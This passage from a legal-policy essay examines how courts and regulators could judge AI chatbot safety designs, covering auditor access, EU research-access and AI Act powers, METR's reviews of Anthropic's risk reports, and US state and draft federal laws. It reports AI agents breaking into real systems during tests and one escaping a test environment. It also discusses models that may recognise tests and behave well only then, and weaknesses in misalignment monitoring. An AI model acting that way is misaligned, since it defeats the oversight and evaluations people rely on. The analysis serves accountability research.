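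Approval protects the makers of some other products much better. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided 7-2 in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that users of a weedkiller could not sue over a missing cancer warning when the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The pesticide statute expressly bars states from adding their own labelling requirements. Dechert expects the reasoning to reach other products covered by similar statutes, including over-the-counter medicines. The ruling leaves the *Wyeth* rule for brand-name drugs in place, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims*.

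AI developers in the United States cannot rely on a comparable approval, because no federal agency licenses chatbots as the FDA licenses drugs. If Congress created such a system, what the statute said about state law could matter as much to injured users as its safety standards. A developer that could add a safeguard without asking permission would resemble the company in *Wyeth*, which could still be sued under state law, unless the statute expressly protected it.

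*Albrecht*'s first condition would be worth copying. If approval protected only developers that had fully informed the regulator, a company with worrying test results would have a strong reason to hand them over. The same condition would improve Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some tort claims. The condition would be hard to apply, because a developer runs thousands of tests and could bury the important one among them. The law would have to require developers to explain their worst results as well as hand over the files.

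### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug claimants have advantages that chatbot users lack. A regulator requires controlled trials before a drug goes on sale, and keeps the results. A drug's formula also stays the same, whereas developers keep changing their chatbots. So a court could learn something from the polyp trial about a patient who had taken Vioxx years before, allowing for differences in dose and duration.

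Chatbots are easier to study than drugs in one respect, because an expert with a preserved model can run the same conversation under both designs as often as the budget allows, whereas nobody can give one patient both drugs and compare what happens. VIGOR's confidence interval was so wide because the trial recorded only 24 heart attacks, and narrowing it would have meant giving Vioxx to thousands more people. If equal numbers of chatbot runs produced 1,000 harmful replies without a safeguard and 200 with it, the ratio would again be 5, but the confidence interval would be roughly 4.3 to 5.8, compared with VIGOR's 1.68 to 20.13.

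Those runs would measure replies, though, not injuries such as the heart attacks measured in VIGOR. To link a design to injuries, a developer would have to randomly give real users different versions and compare what happened to them. The experiment would need an independent board that could see the results as they arrived and stop it. Merck's Alzheimer's trial had no such board, and Psaty and Kronmal argue that every large clinical trial should have one.

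AI testing has no settled equivalent of the intention-to-treat rule. A developer can report failures per reply, per conversation or per user, and can decide afterwards whether a user who left in distress and returned the next day counts once or twice. Psaty and Kronmal could criticise Merck's July figures so effectively because Merck had already committed to a different method. A court examining a chatbot should ask for any plan the developer wrote before testing. If there was none, it should ask for enough of the original conversations to recount the failures.

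## Can outside researchers test a developer's claims?

Outside researchers can check some of what a developer says about its product without a lawsuit. Anyone with an account can catch a chatbot giving a dangerous reply. Researchers usually need the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to find out how well a safeguard works or why the developer chose it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving one group of evaluators access close to that of its own staff. When the evaluators published their first findings, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence they had found most informative.

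### What each kind of access can show

In software testing, *black-box* access means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* access also allows testers to inspect and change its internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues applied this distinction to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With white-box access, an auditor can read a model's weights, see the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply, and train it further. *Grey-box* access falls in between and might include the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. They also described *outside-the-box* access, which covers the developer's documents, code, training data and internal test results.

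When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading private models had, as far as the public knew, received little more than black-box access. The table applies the main kinds of access to the invented chatbot case.

| Access | What a researcher could learn | What would remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public use | That the current chatbot can give a dangerous reply | Which version and filters produced it |
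| Extended queries to a fixed version | How often that version fails in test conversations | How often real users have such conversations |
| Logs | How often real users met the failure | What another design would have done |
| Internal documents | What the developer knew, tested and rejected | Whether the records are accurate and complete |
| White-box access | Whether the model has harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | What the developer knew, and what users would lose from a safer design |

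A black-box tester cannot study the parts of a system separately, as Casper and colleagues point out, and this matters a great deal for a safeguard. Suppose the model behind a chatbot produces harmful replies in a share *h* of test conversations, and a filter stops a share *c* of them. The tester sees only

$$h \times (1-c)$$

A tester who sees harmful replies in 0.3 per cent of conversations can't tell from that rate how often the model itself fails. It might fail in 3 per cent of conversations behind a filter that stops nine failures in ten, or in 0.4 per cent behind a filter that stops one in four. The filter prevents 27 harmful replies per 1,000 conversations in the first case and one in the second. A tester who could switch the filter off would soon know which case applied, without seeing the model's weights.

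White-box access makes it easier to find rare failures. An auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the reply, and use the results to search for a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out harmful abilities it doesn't ordinarily show. But an attack found through these calculations may consist of odd strings of characters that no distressed user would type. It would be good evidence in a dispute about deliberate misuse but weak evidence about an ordinary conversation.

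*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because such testing provides concrete evidence about the particular system and lets auditors try their own inputs. Auditors have to run the chatbot to see what it does, since a design document describes only what the developer meant it to do.

An outside test can still leave the central question open. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model did well enough that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from those tests alone. For the next version, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run its own tests.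 A reader told only that an independent group evaluated the model might assume the group measured everything itself.

Logs have a different weakness: somebody has to know where to look. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

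Anthropic's own staff noticed the gap because they were preparing the material for an outsider. A researcher given only the results of the first search would have had no reason to suspect a fourth incident. This is another reason, in the chatbot case, to ask for a random sample of all conversations as well as the ones the developer selected.

### Researchers' rights under EU law

In the European Union, some researchers can demand data that companies would prefer not to share. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to platforms and search engines the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

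For data that a platform already shows publicly, such as posts and their view counts, qualifying researchers can apply straight to the company. They can work for a university or a nonprofit. For anything else they must become "vetted researchers", which requires them to

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work
- show that they can keep the data secure and that they need it
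- study systemic risks in the EU, or measures against those risks
- promise to publish their results free of charge.

The systemic risks include serious harm to mental well-being and harm to children, so a study of self-harm would be in scope. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, vets the applicants and sends the company a reasoned request. Many of the largest American companies have their EU base in Ireland.

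A delegated act, which fills in the details of an EU law, opened this second route on 29 October 2025. Its preamble gives examples of data that researchers might request, including results from experiments in which a company tests a new feature on some users before releasing it. In the chatbot case, such results might include the missing figure for how well the safeguard works.

The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, a requirement that resembles the alternatives stage of the access test that Cen and colleagues propose for courts. Article 40 has the advantage that a neutral official decides whether the researcher needs the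 data before the company can argue about it.

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on the social network X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which is the easier route. A company that obstructs access to public posts would probably resist even more if researchers asked for its experiments.

Article 40 can cover a chatbot that is part of a designated platform. When the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, it treated Grok, the chatbot built into X, as a source of risk on that platform, so researchers could reasonably ask X for data about it. It is less clear how Article 40 applies to separate chatbot services. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but Article 40 applies only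 once the Commission designates the service. A designation limited to search could also exclude long personal conversations like Adam Raine's, which a design case would need.

Article 40 is for research, so an injured user can't use it to prepare a lawsuit, but they could cite what researchers publish. To protect users' privacy, though, a regulator might give researchers only counts of private conversations, or have them work in a secure room.

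### Testing with and without permission

Outside these rules, researchers depend largely on what developers choose to offer. Some developers have recruited outsiders to attack their models before release, or run contests to find dangerous uses. These programmes mostly provide black-box access, and the developer decides who takes part. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader pilot that examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR described the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A multi-company study makes it easier to tell an unusual practice from a common one, which would help a court applying *The T.J. Hooper*.

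Researchers who test a public chatbot without an invitation risk breaching the company's terms of service, which may prohibit attempts to produce harmful content. Automated systems may also suspend an account that makes hundreds of such attempts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two "safe harbours" for researchers who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. Developers would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for the testing. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualified.

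US policy only partly protects outside researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and it may not cover someone who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, which isn't clearly a security flaw.

Developers reply that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone asking for bomb-making instructions types the same words whether they are testing safety or planning violence, and the company can't reliably tell which. Developers also have reason to worry about misleading results. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box results depend heavily on which prompts the tester picks. A tester who publishes the worst ten replies out of 50,000 gives a poor idea of the risk. These are good arguments for requiring researchers to register a plan, keep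 every result and warn the company before publishing, but they don't justify letting the company prevent publication. A safe harbour with those conditions would also produce better evidence for courts, because the developer could check how the researcher had chosen the prompts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely to have escaped its tests. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the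 damage from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions.

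The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, omitted from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

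These judgments are consistent, because a model that can't do much damage is low-risk even if nobody can tell what it is inclined to do. Anthropic's report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which makes their inclinations harder to judge. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the tests it recognises. As models become more capable, the main reason for METR's agreement weakens, and the safety case has to depend more on the parts that METR trusted least.

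A developer defending its design in court could quote METR's agreement that the risk was low. But that agreement is little evidence in favour of the safeguards, which are usually what plaintiffs challenge in a design claim.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Someone who read only the conclusion of either review would have learned that METR agreed with Anthropic, but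 missed the criticism of how Anthropic had reached its answer.

### Closer access, with redactions

Jurkovic and colleagues began their work before Anthropic changed its terms. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

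The first results came out three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

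The extra access informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared the same day. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, and it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The redactions conflict with Ajeya Cotra's September argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends on judgment calls. Cotra argues that other scientists should be able to see the evidence, both to make their own judgments and to judge the evaluators. Cotra thought METR had come close to this in an August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company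 Hugging Face, because a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. The redactions keep readers from interpreting the November assessment that well.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. Details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and Anthropic also says some information could help malicious actors. Evaluators can be hacked, too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. It believes no sensitive information was exposed but called both incidents near-misses.

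Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce that danger. Auditors can run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it, or work at a secure site under a contract that penalises leaks. The arrangement with METR already resembles the second, since its staff use Anthropic's offices and equipment. These methods protect information while the evaluators work, but they can't resolve the later disagreement about what the public may read, because the company's commercial interest conflicts with the public's interest in checking the work. Under the present terms, Anthropic has the final say over redactions of its confidential information, but a third party, such as a regulator or judge, could decide whether each one was necessary.

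### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems reasonably independent in this sense. It did the September test of Mythos 5.1 without payment, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A court would still want to know whether any donors had large investments in AI companies.

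Personal ties are a bigger problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

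METR's record is some evidence against the suspicion of bias. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning three times in 2026, twice when Anthropic had just expanded METR's access or was about to. But social ties can influence which questions people ask as well as how they answer them, and METR's public criticism doesn't show which questions it didn't ask. Gyges's point about power is stronger. An evaluator that can lose its access at any time has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, even if nobody ever mentions that risk.

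Strict rules on personal ties would exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators, as with court-appointed experts. Evaluators could instead be required to disclose close relationships and be barred only from work on the company concerned, which would exclude fewer people than a ban on any connection. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would make personal ties less worrying, since a second group could check the first group's results.

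### Using an evaluation as evidence

If a claimant in a design case tried to put an evaluator's report before the jury, the developer could object that the report is hearsay because it is a statement made outside court. Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness can sometimes still rely on such a report if specialists in the field would reasonably do so. Rule 702 also requires the expert's testimony to be based on sufficient facts or data. An expert who had read only the public version of the November assessment would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because they could not explain the evidence behind the assessment.

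The claimant could subpoena the evaluators. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally defeat a subpoena by itself, since a judge can issue a protective order. However, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge excuse experts from giving opinions they formed in their own research if neither side has hired them. Evaluators also have a practical reason to resist, since other companies might refuse to let them in if working inside a company regularly led to testimony against it.

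Developers may be the ones who want to use evaluations, as proof of reasonable care. The court should then ask whether the company could choose which reviews to publish. Suppose a reviewer approves a sound design 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 30 per cent of the time. One favourable review makes it three times as likely as before, relative to the alternative, that the design is sound. A company that commissions several independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one provides much weaker evidence:

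| Reviews commissioned | Chance of at least one approval if the design is sound | If it is unsound | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 83% | 1.2 |

There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this with METR, which has published unwelcome findings. But the example shows why a court needs to know how many reviews a developer commissioned and who approved the one it presents.

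The report also has to cover the system and the risk at issue in the case. METR tested Mythos 5 in June and its successor by the start of September, so a user injured in August might have used a version that neither evaluation covered. METR mainly studies catastrophic risks, and its finding that a model probably can't automate research doesn't help a jury decide whether a chatbot responded safely to a suicidal teenager.

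Cen and colleagues argue that existing studies are often a poor substitute for testing a system on the people and inputs at issue, because a model's performance can change substantially between groups. Courts have sometimes overlooked these differences. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges at sentencing consider risk scores from a program whose method was secret, partly because earlier studies had found the scores reasonably accurate. Nobody had tested the program on Wisconsin's population, and the court required a written warning saying so.

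Evaluations may help claimants most before trial. The November assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A claimant in a case on the same subject could use the table to decide which records to request, and tell the judge that an independent specialist had already read them and found them important.

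## How can a regulator judge a design for itself?

METR works inside Anthropic only by agreement, but a regulator with legal powers can demand a developer's records without the developer's consent. It can also demand them before anyone is hurt, whereas a court usually sees them long after an injury. In the chatbot case, an official who read the safeguard tests early enough could press the developer to switch the safeguard on, which would spare 20 people a year from serious harm.

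Few regulators can judge a design for themselves yet. The European Union has the power to, but has only begun to use it. California and New York mostly require reports, and Congress is still arguing about what a federal agency should be able to do.

### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. These rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation that describes how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request.

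Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which can be well before release. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

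These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. All the powers in the table are now in force.

| Article | Power | Reported use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a systemic risk | None |
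| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so | None |
| 93 | The Commission can require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

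The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers and had found the Office very cooperative until then. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that a parallel set of copyright questions was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Refusing to answer is itself punishable, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

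The EU AI Office required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. An outside evaluator who found the documents insufficient could have asked for more, but could not have required the companies to provide it.

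Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents. Article 2 is probably one difficulty, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment. A broad reading of that exemption would give the AI Office the least power while the developer is still making its main design decisions.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also mentioned the Commission's strongest power, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern.

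Article 92 could be very useful in the chatbot case. If the developer's documents don't settle whether it has met its obligations, the Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Its experts might then test the chatbot with and without the safeguard, a comparison most claimants could not arrange. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

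It is less certain that a self-harm safeguard falls within Article 55. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, which might cover harm from a chatbot with tens of millions of European users. However, the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, a company that has good reason to suspect its model contributed to someone's death must also report it within ten days.

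A regulator's findings could also help claimants. EU law presumes a product is defective if it breaks certain safety rules, and a Commission decision that a developer had skipped required testing might help claimants invoke that presumption. They would still have to show that the rule was meant to protect users like them.

### Reports under state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give officials information about the largest developers but no power to test a model or block its release. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it similar to California's law.

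| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public documents | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Similar |
| Notice of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risks; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No special protection; general state employment law applies |
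| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's shorter deadline helps if an incident is still unfolding, because other developers may have the same weakness. California's whistleblower rules may matter more for judging a design, because an employee can tell the state that the company ignored a worrying test result, while an incident notice describes what went wrong.

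California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing about those models. But the law exempts these summaries and the incident notices from public-records requests, so an injured person can't get copies by asking the state. Their lawyer could ask the developer in discovery for everything it sent the state.

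Neither law would help the claimant in the chatbot case much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that seriously harms 30 people a year in separate conversations does not fit that definition. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A regulator will learn little from those counts about whether the other replies were safe.

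The New York legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made officials judge the design itself. The negotiated version dropped the ban.

Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated quickly. Ball points out that some early thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Ball also notes that developers may update a model almost weekly, and would regulate the company and its practices instead of each model. SB 53 partly does this by reserving most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

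### Who could stop a release?

American officials have intervened in AI releases without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Over the summer, export controls forced Anthropic to shut down two of its most advanced models. Officials made that decision in what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company (quoted in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

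Anthropic has since proposed a more formal procedure. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

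According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce therefore could not block the chatbot in the invented example even if it harmed 3,000 people a year instead of 30.

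An imminent danger is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so under Hand's formula the developer should install it. But if the law required an imminent danger, a judge might reasonably find none, and the model would stay on sale without the safeguard.

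Critics compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That bill would also override some state AI laws, but it would let the government stop the deployment of risky models more easily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft's treatment of evaluators mainly because they could certify themselves, without the standards or licences that FRONTIER would require. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

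Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would still have a reason to please developers, who may not rehire one that gives an unwelcome verdict. In Ball's scheme, the government would at least oversee the private certifiers. Commerce could go further and assign an evaluator to each developer, which would also stop companies from commissioning several reviews and showing officials only the best one.

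Critics also object to how the court would decide. According to Hashim, the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would certainly hear about that harm, since the government's case would be about it. The lack of deference seems more serious. American judges usually accept an agency's technical findings if the evidence reasonably supports them. Under the draft, a judge with no AI training might have to choose between rival experts while the danger was growing.

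The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this would probably make it harder to restrict a dangerous model than it is today. Commerce could not later write standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected "sensible policies" the company had promoted since June. After several days of criticism, the company agreed to rewrite the part about state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough". Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft already left state child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Even Hashim says the draft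 has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because it lost the use of two models after a series of phone calls. But a judge could protect the company without approving the order in advance. Congress could let Commerce halt a release for, say, ten days and require the department to justify any longer halt in court. A mistaken order would then cost the developer ten days of sales, which is probably acceptable if the alternative is a catastrophe during the hearing.

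Other proposals focus on reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that a Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In October, senators from both parties were still negotiating another bill, and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

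### The developer's own rules as a yardstick

None of these laws defines a safe model in detail. They leave much of that to the *safety framework*, a document in which a developer describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept.

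In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems there (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

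A standard that the developer has accepted is useful evidence because the company can hardly call it impractical and its own staff decided what to measure. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the Supreme Court of California allowed a jury to consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of due care, partly because such rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are feasible. Breaking them did not automatically prove negligence. If OpenAI had released another model with similar results, a claimant could ask why it had treated the two differently.

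But outsiders can learn little from the decision about how strict the standard was. They know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. To judge the standard, they would also need its scores, the pass mark and the scores of models that OpenAI did release. The AI Office could request all of these under Article 91, at least for models on the European market.

Using frameworks as evidence also gives developers a reason to write weak ones. Suppose one company promises to withhold a chatbot unless its filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous conversations, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If both release chatbots whose filters catch 90 per cent, only the first has clearly broken its promise, although the products are equally dangerous.

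Developers can also change their frameworks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities under its Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI presented the changes as stronger protection, and they may well be, but a company that rewrites a limit as its product approaches that limit should have to explain why. SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. A court should apply the version in force when the developer made the disputed decision.

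OpenAI says that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and it has proposed shared thresholds that every developer would have to meet. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shared threshold would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, but companies could also agree on a low one. Even then, a court could find the whole industry careless under *The T.J. Hooper*.

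Courts and regulators could discourage vague frameworks by crediting developers for following one only if it sets measurable limits and someone outside the company has checked the results. The company with the 95 per cent rule would then benefit from its promise when its filter passed. A framework may also omit the harm in dispute. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes one that defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI could follow that part and still fail to take reasonable care of one distressed teenager.

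### Staff, independence and borrowed tests

Shortly before its powers took effect, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each of the more than 30 companies it had to supervise. If each company released four models or major updates a year, and a proper evaluation took four people three months, the unit could evaluate fewer than a third of them, even if it did nothing else.

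Large fines can partly make up for a small staff. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue saves $4 million by leaving out a safeguard that the law requires, and the regulator catches one such violation in 20.

| Highest penalty | Amount | Expected cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $75 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill, for a violation lasting a year | $91 million | $4.6 million |
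| SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 |

Only the EU's fine leaves a comfortable margin, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Officials must also be able to prove the violation, which requires skilled staff, and developers can pay such people far more.

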